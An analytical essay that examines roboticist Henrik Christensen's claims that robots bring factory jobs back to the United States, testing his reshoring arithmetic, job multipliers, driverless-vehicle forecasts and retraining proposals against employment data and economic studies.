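# Henrik Christensen on robots, automation and the future of jobs

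## Christensen, the robotics roadmaps and his position on jobs

Henrik Christensen is a Danish-born roboticist at the University of California San Diego and the lead editor of the US robotics roadmaps, a series of reports to policymakers on the uses of robots and the research and policies they call for. Since at least 2013 he has publicly argued, mostly about American manufacturing, that robots change jobs more than they destroy them. Over several decades, companies moved a good deal of factory work from the United States to Asia, where wages were lower. Christensen holds that robots make it affordable to bring some of that work back, that the returning factories support other jobs around them, and that people who lose their jobs can learn new ones.

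Christensen approaches the question of jobs as an engineer, and he uses other people's employment figures. He makes his argument partly in interviews, where the words are his alone, and partly in papers and roadmaps that he wrote with anywhere from three to more than a hundred co-authors.

### Career and business interests

Christensen has held posts at Aalborg University in Denmark, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, according to *Henrik I. Christensen*, a biography from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). He joined the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in 2006. He won the Engelberger Award, the robotics industry's highest honour, in 2011 and became founding director of Georgia Tech's Institute for Robotics and Intelligent Machines in 2013, according to Xconomy's *New U.S. “Roadmap” Lays Out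 Routes to Accelerate Robotic Technologies* (November 2016). UC San Diego hired him in July 2016 to run its Contextual Robotics Institute, which he hoped to make one of the world's top five within five years, as Robbins reported in *How robots will change the workforce* (2016).

He also has business interests in the field. A speaker agency's biography, *Henrik I. Christensen*, lists him as a co-founder of Robust.AI, a robotics company, and of ROBO Global, the firm behind a family of stock-market indexes of robotics and AI companies. VettaFi, which charges investment funds to use those indexes, confirms only that he is a strategic adviser to the indexes. In an interview with VettaFi that looked ahead to 2026, he said that investors had greatly overvalued companies building humanoid robots and had probably undervalued the makers of traditional ones. Makers of traditional robots are the kind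 of company a robotics index holds. His claims about jobs may still be right, but he has a stake in the industry whose effects he describes, and newspaper readers would not know this if an article called him only a professor.

### The roadmaps

The US series began in 2009, and new editions followed in 2013, 2016, 2020 and 2024. Its sponsor is the Computing Community Consortium, a committee of computing researchers funded by the National Science Foundation. The introduction to the consortium's *A Roadmap for US Robotics* (2024) gives the theme of each edition. The 2009 theme was productivity after the economic downturn. Nine universities, including Georgia Tech, organised that edition with the Tech Collaborative, according to Christensen's slides *What to expect for 2020?* (2019). The 2013 edition covered robots beyond the factory floor, a subject that the earthquake in Japan had made pressing.

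By 2016, reshoring, or bringing production back from abroad, was a major concern. That year's edition had more than 150 authors, according to the robotics news site Robohub. The 2020 edition, *A Roadmap for US Robotics* by Christensen, Amato and colleagues, has fifteen named authors, and its theme was growth after COVID-19. Christensen presented it in a keynote at a robotics industry event, according to ASME's *2020 Updated U.S. Robotics Roadmap Released by Consortium of Universities*. Artificial intelligence, a shortage of workers and sustainability shaped the 2024 edition.

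Many people contributed to that latest edition. In June 2023 the organisers called for two-page white papers. They received roughly 60, added another 60 from a related exercise, and invited participants from universities and industry to three workshops in Philadelphia, Austin and Arizona. A team of twelve, ten of them academics, then spent a weekend in San Diego turning the material into chapters with the help of six graduate students. Christensen signed the preface. A sentence from a roadmap is therefore weak evidence of his own views, even where it agrees with them.

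The sentence also comes from people who want public money for robotics. The 2024 contributors ask the government to make robotics a national priority again, to fund research through one programme with a single point of application, to revive a dormant congressional caucus on robotics, and to invest in training at trade schools and colleges. Many of them would be applicants to the programme they propose. Even so, they do not always play down job losses. Their section on the workforce lists displacement (the loss of a worker's job or tasks because a machine now does them) in manufacturing, transport and customer service, and warns of wider inequality and possible social unrest. The same section ends with the statement that economic growth "is achieved through both automation and hiring". The contributors did not reconcile the two passages, perhaps because they wrote the report as a large group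 in a weekend.

The funding request is modeled on the National Robotics Initiative, which President Obama announced in 2011, two years after the first roadmap. Several federal agencies, including the National Science Foundation and NASA, used it to jointly fund research on robots that work beside people. Its annual budget started at more than $100 million, according to the 2024 roadmap, and Christensen told Xconomy in 2016 that it had provided about $400 million by then. The government ended it between the 2020 and 2024 editions of the roadmap.

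Accounts differ on how much the first roadmap contributed to the National Robotics Initiative (NRI). The 2024 contributors write that the roadmap "resulted in" the initiative. ERVA, one of the sponsors, repeats their sentence almost word for word in its notice *2024 Robotics Roadmap Now Available*, so the notice is not independent confirmation. Xconomy reports that the roadmap helped build support. Christensen himself co-wrote the most reserved account, *Next Generation Robotics* (Christensen, Okamura and colleagues, 2016), which describes the 2009 and 2013 roadmaps as "not directly aligned with the NRI". Xconomy's version seems the safest, because the roadmap came first and made a case for federal research, but none of these accounts traces a federal decision back to it.

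Christensen wrote the global roadmap of April 2026 alone, without workshops or a committee, so its judgements on work and workers can fairly count as his. Robohub's *Global robotics technology roadmap* (2026) describes it as a 52-page position paper based on published research, industry statistics and his visits to laboratories on three continents. The roadmap covers Europe and Asia as well as the United States and is meant for company strategists as well as governments.

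### The argument in four steps

Christensen has made the parts of his case separately, over many years. *Robotics Enabling the Workforce* (Christensen, Gini and colleagues, 2020), a short four-author white paper for the Computing Community Consortium, brings them together. Like the roadmaps, it includes a request for public investment.

The case starts with reshoring. Robots raise labour productivity, meaning output per worker or per hour worked, which offsets higher American wages. A factory that would otherwise lose money in the United States can therefore cover its costs. Christensen told Xconomy in 2016, speaking of work that had returned from Asia, "If we hadn't used automation, those jobs would not have come back".

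Each new factory job is said to create spin-off jobs elsewhere in the economy, because the factory buys from suppliers and its workers spend their wages nearby. The number of spin-off jobs per factory job is called the job multiplier. The 2020 roadmap uses a multiplier of 2.3, taken from Andrew Liveris's 2011 book *Make It in America*.

The third step is to retrain workers whose jobs are disappearing. The 2020 roadmap calls for public investment in "lifelong learning" for this purpose. Finally, robots create new occupations. People have to design, build, operate and maintain the robots, and Christensen expects other occupations to emerge that are harder to foresee, as happened after offices adopted computers.

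Of these steps, reshoring, spin-off jobs and new occupations are predictions about how many jobs there will be, while retraining affects who gets them. If retraining fails, the new jobs may still appear, but the people who lost the old ones will not fill them. The spin-off jobs also depend on the factories returning, and the rise in productivity that makes an American factory affordable also means that it needs fewer workers for the same output.

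### Tasks, jobs and net jobs

A task is a single piece of work, such as lifting a car door into place or typing a letter, and a job is the set of tasks an employer pays one person to do. A machine can take over a task without eliminating the job, with other tasks filling the time. Christensen's favourite example, from an extract in *Henrik Christensen interview* (Siegel, 2013), is the office typing pool. The typing work disappeared, and administrative staff took on other duties.

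The distinction is useful, but it does not by itself favour the optimist, because whether a job survives depends on how many of its tasks machines can do. RethinkX's *What will happen to all the jobs* (2026) starts from the same distinction but reaches the opposite conclusion. The think tank, which expects humanoid robots to disrupt human labour, predicts that robots will at first take dangerous and repetitive tasks and free people for better ones. It argues that this early period will give a false impression that robots merely improve existing jobs.

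Net jobs are jobs created minus jobs lost, for a stated place and period. In an invented example, a company closes a plant abroad with 1,000 workers and opens a highly automated one in South Carolina with 300. On the 2.3 multiplier, the new plant brings 690 further jobs, so the United States gains 990. The other country loses 1,000 jobs at the plant, plus any lost around it, so the world has fewer jobs overall. Reshoring can therefore support a claim about jobs in the United States, but not a claim that robots add jobs worldwide.

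Counts at a single workplace have a similar weakness. The global roadmap, which circulates in Chinese translation as *全球机器人技术路线图 2025-2035* (Christensen, 2026), reports that the need for reliability and maintenance staff rose by 30 per cent at Amazon's highly automated Shreveport warehouse. Christensen takes this to support the view that logistics robots will complement workers rather than replace them in the near term. The figure covers only one kind of job at one site, so it does not show how many people pick and pack there, or how many fewer some other warehouse now employs.

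### What he has said since 2013

Christensen's earliest statement in this sequence is also his most confident. In April 2013, he told the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that the net number of jobs created worldwide "is actually going up; it's not going down," according to Georgia Tech's summary of the interview, *Robots Are Not Killing Jobs* (2013). He granted that some low-skilled work would disappear and that finding enough skilled people would be hard. But the worldwide total can rise because populations and economies grow, whatever effect robots have on it.

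In November 2016 Christensen told Xconomy that the growth of robotics in manufacturing and job growth in the United States showed "a strong correlation". But when Robbins asked him in December whether the country would see a net increase or decrease in jobs, he answered, "To be honest with you, we don't know." He mentioned a recent study by the National Academies, the body that advises the US government on science, which had too little data to settle the question. He expected automation to bring manufacturing jobs back from overseas and driverless vehicles to put taxi and truck drivers out of work.

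The two answers are compatible, since the first is about what had already happened alongside robots in factories and the second is about the future of the whole economy. Nor was he strictly retracting his 2013 remarks when he said "we don't know", because those were about the world. Still, this is the clearest change in his confidence in the record, since he was asked directly whether the net figure would be positive or negative, declined to say, and explained why.

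By February 2018 he had a slogan, "It's about empowering people. It's not about replacing people." He said it in a video interview that his university picked up as UC San Diego Jacobs School of Engineering's *It's about empowering people; it's not about replacing people* (2018). The slogan describes what robots are for, so it does not show that he had returned to optimism about jobs. A company can buy a machine to empower its staff and end up needing fewer of them.

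Christensen and colleagues were more cautious in the 2020 white paper, which is largely consistent with the "we don't know" of 2016. They wrote that using robots "does not necessarily mean a reduction in jobs", which rules out only the view that robots must reduce employment. In support, they cited a strong correlation over ten years between robot sales and employment growth, though both tend to rise when the economy expands. They also reported that most of the new jobs had been in unskilled or modestly skilled work, which fits poorly with the shift "from unskilled labor to skilled labor" that Christensen had described in 2013.

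His public appearances since 2025 have added few figures. The UC San Diego Contextual Robotics Institute's *Press Clips* list a September 2025 interview with the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade body, about healthcare robots, autonomous mobility and programming robot hands. They also list a visit by the TV station CBS 8 in December 2025, after companies such as Amazon had said robots could remove the need for hundreds of thousands of workers. The institute's summary of the visit mentions robots "designed to work alongside humans" and attributes no forecast to Christensen. In March 2026 he was a guest on a US Navy podcast. Lebsack (2026), summarising the episode in *Next Level Podcast*, writes that he suggested robots "may create jobs" while AI produces first drafts in art and writing and leaves the finer work to people. The "may" could be Lebsack's, but it matches the caution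 of 2020.

The global roadmap, a month later, shows a change in the substance of Christensen's position, although his vocabulary is almost the same. In its brief section on the workforce, he cites a McKinsey Global Institute projection that automation could force as many as 375 million workers worldwide to change occupation by 2030. He then makes the robotics community responsible for investing in retraining alongside deployment and for designing systems that augment workers instead of replacing them. In 2018 he had described robotics as "empowering people", but by 2026 he was treating empowerment as something engineers have to bring about when automation could displace workers on a very large scale.

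His latest text on the subject, *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* (Bethel, Christensen and colleagues, October 2026), focuses on a shortage of workers. It responds to a federal decision that blocks new foreign-made mobile robots from the American market. The six authors warn that the restriction could make automation more expensive just when companies need it to cope with labour constraints, and could slow reshoring. They ask for sustained federal investment over a decade. Their concern about workers is that too few have the right training, and they write that most of the people who would eventually build a domestic robot industry are still in grade school.

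## How robots are meant to bring factory jobs back

Christensen's case for reshoring is that robots offset higher American wages by reducing labor's share of each product's cost. In January 2013 he told an audience at a Chicago trade show that companies could make things offshore or "use automation and do it onshore", as Hand reported in *Robotics Save American Jobs, Not Kill Them* (2013). He was responding to a television report that had blamed robots for job losses. He said he had heard the same complaint at the White House, where officials asked why an administration devoted to creating jobs should talk to people who were killing jobs.

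### The arithmetic

In an invented example, a plant abroad employs 100 workers at $8 an hour and spends $100 an hour shipping its goods to American customers, for a total of $900 an hour. An American plant with 100 workers at $30 an hour would cost $3,000 an hour, so nobody builds one. With robots that cost $100 an hour, 25 people can do the work of 100. The American plant would then cost $850 an hour, with $750 going to wages and $100 to the robots, and the company would save $50 an hour by moving production there.

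The United States gains 25 jobs and the other country loses 100. The United States could not have gained many more, because a plant with 27 workers would cost $910 an hour and the move would no longer pay. At these wages, robots have to eliminate nearly three quarters of the jobs before the rest can come back.

At an American plant that already employs 100 people, the same robots quadruple output per worker, so 25 people can make what 100 did. The plant would have to sell four times as much to keep all its workers. Lower costs allow lower prices, which help sales, but few products have a market that would grow fourfold. If sales stay flat, the 75 jobs lost cancel out the gains from three returning plants. But if the plant would otherwise have closed or moved abroad, the robots save 25 jobs. The Computing Community Consortium's 2020 roadmap suggests that work kept in the country this way may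 matter more than work that returns, but it does not estimate how much work is kept.

A harder problem for the argument is that the foreign plant can buy robots too. With 25 workers at $8 an hour, plus $100 an hour for robots and $100 for shipping, its hourly cost would be $400, less than half the American figure. Foxconn, which assembles electronics mostly in China, was already planning this in 2015, when its founder hoped to automate 70 per cent of assembly within three years (Sprovieri, 2015, *Robots Save Jobs, They Don't Lose Them*). The Computing Community Consortium's 2024 roadmap puts China at 392 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees and the United States at 285.

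Still, automation in both countries shrinks the American plant's disadvantage from $2,100 an hour to $450. Quick delivery, tariffs or fear of a broken supply chain might make up for $450, but could hardly make up for $2,100. The most defensible version of Christensen's claim seems to be that robots make cheap labour matter less, and companies then bring factories back for some other reason. This also fits the 2024 roadmap, which lists automation as a cause of reshoring alongside trade barriers, the supply failures of the pandemic and customers who want customised goods quickly.

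Andrew Liveris, whose book Christensen and his co-authors cite for their job multiplier, rejects the idea that labour costs drive advanced manufacturing out of the United States. When he ran Dow Chemical, he called it "totally 100% wrong", according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. He said that wages are often a small part of total cost and that Germany keeps a strong high-tech manufacturing sector. He blamed taxes and uncertain government policy. If he is right about an industry, robots that save labour there will save little money and attract few factories.

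### How many further jobs

Christensen told the Chicago audience in 2013 that every manufacturing job creates 1.3 jobs in other areas. He and his colleagues wrote in the 2020 white paper that each new manufacturing job generates "2.3 more jobs in the surrounding communities". For the 25 returning jobs in the example, the 2013 figure would add 32.5 jobs, for a total of 57.5, and the 2020 figure would add 57.5, for a total of 82.5.

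The two figures differ by exactly one, as they would if 2.3 included the factory job itself. Some economists do count that way. In *New Study Shows That BMW Manufacturing Remains a Significant Economic Driver*, DiIanni explains that a study for BMW gives its South Carolina plant a multiplier of 3.5, meaning that every 10 jobs at the plant are associated with 25 elsewhere in the state, for a total of 35. If the 2.3 is the same kind of number, the word "more" in the white paper is a mistake, because it would mean counting every factory job twice. Liveris writes in *Make It in America* that a dollar of factory sales supports $1.40 of output in other sectors, but this does not settle the question because it is a multiplier for output, not jobs.

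He also writes that manufacturing supported nearly 7 million outside jobs in 2009. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the study behind that figure, by a manufacturers' trade association, put outside jobs at 6.8 million and factory jobs at 11.8 million. That is about 0.6 outside jobs per factory job, less than half of Christensen's lower figure. Yet Liveris told an interviewer in Fortune's *Dow's new direction* (2012) that every job he created in advanced manufacturing brought five to eight more.

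Other estimates vary as widely. The MAPI Foundation, a manufacturers' research group, puts the figure at 3.4 for each job that makes goods for final buyers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Employment multipliers per 100 direct jobs, by major private-sector industry group* gives the highest estimate, 7.4 for makers of durable goods such as cars and machinery. The Alliance for American Manufacturing, an advocacy group, funded the institute's work, and BMW commissioned the study of its own plant.

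| Source | Further jobs per factory job | Further jobs if 25 factory jobs return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trade association data for 2009, in Knowledge at Wharton | 0.6 | 14 |
| Christensen in 2013, in Hand | 1.3 | 33 |
| Christensen and colleagues, 2020 | 2.3 | 58 |
| Study for BMW, in DiIanni | 2.5 | 63 |
| MAPI Foundation | 3.4 | 85 |
| Economic Policy Institute, durable goods | 7.4 | 186 |

Much of the spread comes from what each estimate includes. Of the Economic Policy Institute's 744 further jobs per 100 factory jobs, 289 are at suppliers and 455 are induced jobs, which depend on workers' spending. A plant where 25 people make what 100 used to make still buys the same quantity of parts, so it supports as many supplier jobs as before. That helps Christensen's case, because a multiplier measured at ordinary factories will understate supplier jobs per worker at a highly automated one.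 But the plant's payroll is smaller, so it supports fewer induced jobs. Induced jobs also disappear when an existing plant automates and lets people go, so anyone who applies a multiplier to the factory jobs gained should apply the induced part of it to those lost.

All of this assumes that people are available to take the extra jobs. The 2024 roadmap describes a labour shortage, with 601,000 unfilled factory jobs in December 2023 and 71 per cent of surveyed manufacturers naming recruitment and retention as their main problem. It supports using robots because companies cannot find staff. When workers are that scarce, a new factory mostly hires people who already have jobs, so the multiplier is a poor guide to the net number of jobs created.

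### Lenovo and BMW

In a 2016 interview with Xconomy, Christensen offered Lenovo's plant in North Carolina and BMW's in South Carolina as the model for American manufacturing. "We're bringing back jobs that used to be in Asia," he said. Both plants have added workers, but neither is a clear case of robots bringing jobs back.

Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, announced in 2012 that it would assemble laptops and desktops in the town of Whitsett and hire 115 people, according to the North Carolina Department of Commerce's *Lenovo to Open Computer Manufacturing Line in North Carolina* (2012). The head of its North American business gave three reasons for choosing the United States over Mexico or China, which AP's *Lenovo Marks First US Manufacturing Plant in NC* summed up as "quicker, closer and custom". Automation was not one of them, though it may still have made the plant affordable, as Christensen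 believes. Lenovo was paying for speed rather than looking for the cheapest place to build a computer.

The plant has since moved on to making servers. In September 2025 Lenovo announced a $77 million expansion with more than 400 new jobs, according to Laissle's *Lenovo to expand Guilford County facility, add 400 jobs* (2025). By the summer of 2026 it had doubled the floor space and expected to add about 1,000 jobs eventually, citing demand for AI equipment and faster delivery to customers, according to StorageNewsletter's *Lenovo Doubles the Size of its US Manufacturing Facility in North Carolina*. In Tom's Hardware's *An inside tour of Lenovo’s North Carolina AI server manufacturing line expansion*, a reporter who walked the production lines counted roughly 380 to 400 operators, each with about 1,000 hours of training. The article describes the assembly stations and cooling equipment in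 detail but mentions no robots. Employment has more than tripled since 2013, but a boom in orders explains the latest growth better than automation does.

BMW's plant in Spartanburg has more than 2,600 robots in three body shops, according to BMW Group's *First North American press shop*. The plant is not an example of reshoring, because BMW is a German company that first built cars in the United States in 1994 (BMW Manufacturing, 2017) and had no earlier American production to bring back.

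Spartanburg is better evidence that an automated factory can keep hiring. Its workforce grew from about 6,500 in 2011 to more than 11,000 in 2021, DiIanni reports. Most of that growth had happened by 2017, when the plant employed 10,000 people, according to My Auto World. Production also set a record in each of the three years to 2016, when the plant built 411,171 vehicles. In 2025 it built only slightly more, 412,799, according to IMPO's *BMW to Build a New Electric SUV at Expanded South Carolina Auto Plant*. This fits the rule about output and output per worker, because the plant did most of its hiring while its output was rising. We can't tell from these figures how many people BMW would have hired with fewer robots.

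### The correlation with factory jobs

For the country as a whole, Christensen relies on a "strong correlation" between robots and jobs. When he described it to Xconomy in 2016, American factories had added 900,000 jobs in six years. The 2020 white paper puts the gain at 1.1 million over a decade. That year's roadmap puts it at 1.2 million since 2010, a period in which suppliers shipped 180,000 robots to American companies, and concludes that factory jobs are growing "as more robots are adopted".

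Reshoring accounts for little of this. The same contributors report that about 78,000 jobs had returned from abroad since 2010, which is 6.5 per cent of the 1.2 million. Even if each returned job created 2.3 more, reshoring would have added only about 257,000 jobs nationwide in a decade.

The correlation also depends heavily on the starting date. A count from early 2010 begins when factory employment was at its lowest, near 11.5 million, after a deep recession. Liveris writes that manufacturing had lost 5.5 million jobs, a third of the total, between 2001 and 2010. American factories were installing robots in those years too, so measured from 2001, the correlation between robots and jobs is negative. The later gain of 1.2 million jobs recovers less than a quarter of the loss.

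The car industry shows how economic recovery could have produced both trends even after 2010. Christensen told Xconomy that 42 per cent of the robots sold in the United States went to the car industry. Carmakers needed a federal bailout in 2009. As car sales recovered, they rehired workers and bought new equipment, and they would have done some of both regardless of how robots affect employment.

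The years since 2020 are a useful test because the authors had not seen them. Factory employment stood at 12.7 million in November 2026, according to *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026), a summary of official figures by the financial blog Wolf Street. That is about 1.2 million above the 2010 low, the same gain the roadmap's contributors had counted in 2020. Companies kept installing robots, nearly 35,000 in 2021 alone, so the number of robots at work grew while the number of factory jobs did not. Annual robot sales, which the white paper compares with employment, had levelled off after a peak of about 40,000 in 2018. Sales and jobs may therefore still look correlated, as expected if both follow the business cycle.

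Manufacturing added 13,000 jobs in November 2026 and has gained 117,000 since a low in December 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Wolf Street attributes the rise to orders for AI infrastructure, and the November gains were partly in electronic components and machinery. In *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn doubts how strong the recovery is. He notes that figures from the payroll company ADP are essentially flat, and that even the official series shows very little recovery among production workers, the people who would staff a returning assembly line.

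### Studies that try to isolate the effect of robots

In his 2013 talk Christensen also cited a study of what happens after companies invest in technology. He said unemployment rises at first, but three to five years later employment recovers to a much higher level, with long-term job growth of 12 to 15 per cent in Europe and Japan. Hand does not name the study, so readers cannot check how it separated the effect of technology from general economic growth.

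The best-known American attempt to isolate the effect of robots on jobs found evidence against Christensen's view. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo studied the years 1990 to 2007 and compared 722 local labour markets with different shares of jobs in industries that were adopting robots quickly, such as car making. A national boom or recession affects all these areas, so comparing them gives better evidence about robots than a national correlation does. To separate the effect of robots from purely American trends, they measured each industry's progress in robotics by its adoption of robots in Europe. They estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent.

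That is direct evidence against the view that robots had been adding jobs in the United States. Its main weakness as a test of Christensen's argument is that the data end in 2007, before the reshoring he talks about, and most of the robots in them went into factories that were already in the country. The study therefore mainly covers plants like the one in the invented example that cuts 75 jobs, and hardly any like the one that returns with 25.

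Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied 14 industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007, comparing fast adopters of robots with slow ones. According to Sprovieri, robots added 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, about 16 per cent of the total. This is good support for the first link in Christensen's chain. Sprovieri concludes that robots "create and save manufacturing jobs", but the results he reports are about productivity and economic growth. In the published version, *Robots at Work* (2018), Graetz and Michaels found no significant effect on total employment, which contradicts the claim that robots destroy jobs overall but does not support the claim that they create them.

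Only one of these comparisons, Chen and Frey's *Robots and reshoring* (2024), looks at reshoring itself, using local labour markets in eight European countries. In Italy, Norway and the United Kingdom, areas with more robots lost significant numbers of jobs. In Germany, Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Spain, Chen and Frey found no statistically significant effect on employment. They found some support for two explanations of this difference, that some countries had invested more in other technologies that create jobs and that robots had brought production home. Christensen's mechanism therefore probably does operate in places. But robots generally reduced manufacturing employment, and the gains that seem to have offset this were in other sectors.

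## Who loses work, and whether retraining can keep up

When robots reduce factory employment and other sectors add as many jobs, some people have to change occupations. Christensen has been fairly consistent about who they are. According to Georgia Tech, in 2013 he named people whose jobs involve heavy lifting, high precision or constant repetition, and people in low-skill jobs in other industries. In 2016 he told Robbins that "unskilled laborers are the ones who are in danger", and he also expected many truck and taxi drivers to lose their work.

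He also noted that automation can displace people who work away from the automated site. He said Amazon was printing books in its local distribution centres, which reduced the work of transporting them. A company that retrains only the staff of its automated sites would leave out the drivers affected.

### Driverless transport by 2020

In the same interview, Christensen said the United States would have "fully automated, driverless transportation" by 2020. When Robbins asked whether the technology was that far along, Christensen said driverless cars were "10, 15 years out", or 2026 to 2031. He did not explain the difference between the two estimates.

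Read literally, the first forecast just about came true, but Christensen gave the date in answer to a question about employment, and on employment he was wrong. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, but a single service in one metropolitan area put few drivers out of work.

The later dates look much better. Waymo now operates in 15 American cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*), and in February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week. Since October anyone in San Diego, where Christensen works, has been able to hail a Waymo (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). In California the company completed 1.53 million driverless rides in September, 50 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the state regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California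 Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

That is about 357,000 rides a week. If we assume a full-time driver completes 80 trips a week, Waymo is doing the work of roughly 4,500 drivers in California, or fewer if passengers would not otherwise have taken some of those trips. Staff still help the cars remotely about four times per 100 rides. It is unclear how fast the service can grow. Nearly half the miles its cars drove in California last quarter carried no passenger, and the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million.

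Trucks are further behind. The most mature driverless fleets in Christensen's 2026 roadmap work in mines. Hundreds of trucks drive themselves in Western Australia, and 56 do so at a Chinese coal project, alongside more than 800 vehicles with people in them. On public roads, the American company Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston only in May 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.7 million heavy-truck drivers on American payrolls in May 2016 and more than 2 million in May 2024. Driverless trucks had not reduced the total by then, although they may have been too few to affect it.

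The delay helps Christensen's argument because drivers have had years longer to prepare than he expected, but it also makes his dates hard to plan around. A trucker who believed him and retrained in 2017 would have left an occupation that kept growing. Another who now ignores all such forecasts could be unprepared when one comes true. Governments face the same problem when deciding how many training places to fund.

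Christensen's new date, in the 2026 roadmap, is 2030. By then he expects the largest logistics companies, such as Amazon and Walmart, to have automated work inside their warehouses almost completely. He thinks delivery to the door may need people until 2035. If he is right about warehouses this time, workers there who need a new trade have only about four years to learn one.

### "Fast enough"

Christensen told Robbins that the question was whether displaced workers could be retrained "fast enough" for new jobs in areas like manufacturing. He took for granted that the jobs would be there, which is a large assumption because the 78,000 jobs that returned from abroad in the 2010s would employ fewer than 4 per cent of the country's heavy-truck drivers. Even if there are enough jobs, displaced drivers will benefit only if they can do the work, which is why he says a good outcome depends on retraining.

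Robbins suggested that many people already had the chance to learn new skills and did not take it. Christensen replied that in Georgia, where he used to live, 34 per cent of the population never finishes high school, and that these people would not be able to retrain for the new jobs.

The figure is too high. Census Bureau surveys from the mid-2010s show that about 14 per cent of Georgians aged 25 and over had no high-school diploma or equivalent. Christensen may have been remembering an old graduation rate. In 2011 only about 67 per cent of Georgia's students graduated within four years of starting high school, though some of the others finished late or passed an equivalency exam. By 2016 the four-year rate had risen to about 79 per cent. The group he was worried about is less than half as large as he suggested, but his concern still applies because people without a diploma are especially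 likely to hold the unskilled jobs he expects robots to take.

Christensen proposed making sure that people get enough education to retrain later. That would help someone who is ten years old today, but not a 50-year-old warehouse worker who left school early. For that worker, the realistic alternative to retraining may be income support.

Robbins raised the idea of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Christensen thought it would be "a really hard thing" for American lawmakers to approve, because it would mean much higher taxes and a departure from the current political system. He did not say whether he would want such a policy. He saw a trend towards basic income in Sweden, which he said had cut the working week from 40 hours to 30. In fact, only a few Swedish employers, including a care home in Gothenburg, had tried six-hour days, and a shorter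 week is a different policy from a basic income. His answer includes no provision for people who can neither keep their jobs nor retrain.

### Robots for jobs that nobody takes

In recent years Christensen and his co-authors have put more weight on a different reply to fears about displacement, that employers cannot find enough workers. The Computing Community Consortium's 2024 roadmap reports seven available workers for every ten open jobs. It also reports 300,000 factory jobs in February 2024 that "cannot be filled", and a similar number in warehousing.

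The argument holds as long as robots only do jobs that nobody would have taken. If there are seven workers for ten openings, three robots can fill the remaining jobs without displacing anyone, but a fourth would take a job that somebody could have had.

The argument depends on the ratio of unemployed people to job openings, which changed quickly. At the end of 2023, the whole economy had about seven unemployed people for every ten openings. By July 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted slightly more unemployed people than openings, and manufacturing openings had fallen from 601,000 in December 2023 to below half a million. Particular places and trades can still be short of workers when the national totals balance, but the national figure no longer supports the contributors' general claim of a labor shortage.

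Openings are also a poor measure of jobs that cannot be filled. The bureau counts any position for which an employer is recruiting at the end of the month, and employers fill many of these within weeks. A labour market with normal turnover always has some openings. The contributors do not explain how they decided that 300,000 of the factory openings could not be filled.

Accounts also differ somewhat on what kind of shortage this is. The 2024 contributors write that before the pandemic the number of trained workers in manufacturing and warehousing roughly matched the number of positions, but Christensen and colleagues wrote in 2020 that many better-paid jobs were going unfilled because people lacked the training for them. A lack of people is a reason to buy robots, but a lack of training calls for teaching, and robots may make it worse if the people who run them need scarce skills.

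In the 2026 roadmap Christensen extends the argument to drivers, warehouse staff and builders. In 2016 he had described truck drivers as about to lose their jobs, but he now describes a chronic shortage of them in the logistics industry. Both descriptions can be true at different times, but they have opposite implications for a young person considering truck driving.

Christensen reports that the American construction industry was short of 454,000 workers in 2025, and recommends a federal programme to cut the labour needed in commercial building by 30 per cent by 2030. Construction employs about 8 million people, so the shortage is under 6 per cent of the workforce. Unless companies build much more, a 30 per cent cut would eliminate many existing jobs as well as make up for the shortage.

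Displaced workers also fill vacancies. A taxi driver who loses work to Waymo could take a warehouse job with little training, unless a robot has already filled it. The more companies use robots to deal with labor shortages, the more retraining has to prepare people for skilled jobs, which take longer to learn.

### What Christensen and his co-authors propose

In the 2020 white paper, Christensen and his three colleagues want schools to teach robotics to every child during the school day, because after-school clubs and summer camps reach only some children. For adults, they ask for investment in job training and in chances to learn "completely new skills". They do not say how much it would cost, who would teach or how many people it should reach.

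The training chapter of the 2024 roadmap recommends that trade schools teach robot maintenance and automation technology, though it acknowledges that most of them cannot afford the equipment. It also recommends that colleges combine robotics with subjects such as ethics and business, and that employers offer courses and short certificates that staff can complete at their own pace. Partnerships of government, schools and companies would seek subsidies, run local training and agree on a common list of skills. Christensen described the roadmap as partly about "retraining our workforce" in a statement quoted in IEEE-USA's *Navigating the Future*.

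Much of this would help people who still have an employer or are young enough for college. Workplace training cannot reach workers who have been laid off. The contributors mention job-transition programmes and safety nets elsewhere in the roadmap, but only as matters for policymakers to debate.

In 2026 Christensen called for retraining workers alongside robot deployment, and cited Germany's high-tech strategy as a plan that includes this. That is better than waiting for layoffs. But he gives the idea only one sentence, and he sets no target for workers comparable to his targets for robots, such as 50,000 installations at small European manufacturers by 2030.

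The most concrete proposal for displaced workers comes from *Imperative for Educating the Next Generation Robotics Technology Workforce*, by Holly Yanco, Odest Chadwicke Jenkins and colleagues. It calls for a national programme that would seek out people whose jobs are likely to be automated, give them financial incentives to retrain and fit around their schedules. It also calls for training centres in more places, and points to companies near existing plants that already pay people to train for specific jobs. Christensen is not among the paper's five authors, whom Gill (2025) also lists in *CCC Quadrennial Paper Addresses Educating the Next Generation Robotics Technology Workforce*, but he wrote the 2020 white paper with Yanco and Jenkins, and the new paper cites his 2024 roadmap.

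### Whether retraining works

Retraining would have to make up for a large loss of earnings. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), the economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed Pennsylvania workers with at least six years in their jobs. Those who left struggling companies had long-term earnings losses averaging 25 per cent a year, and the losses were large even among people who found work at similar companies. Recession and industrial decline, not robots, caused most of these layoffs, but steelworkers and truck drivers who lose their jobs both have experience that a new employer may not pay for.

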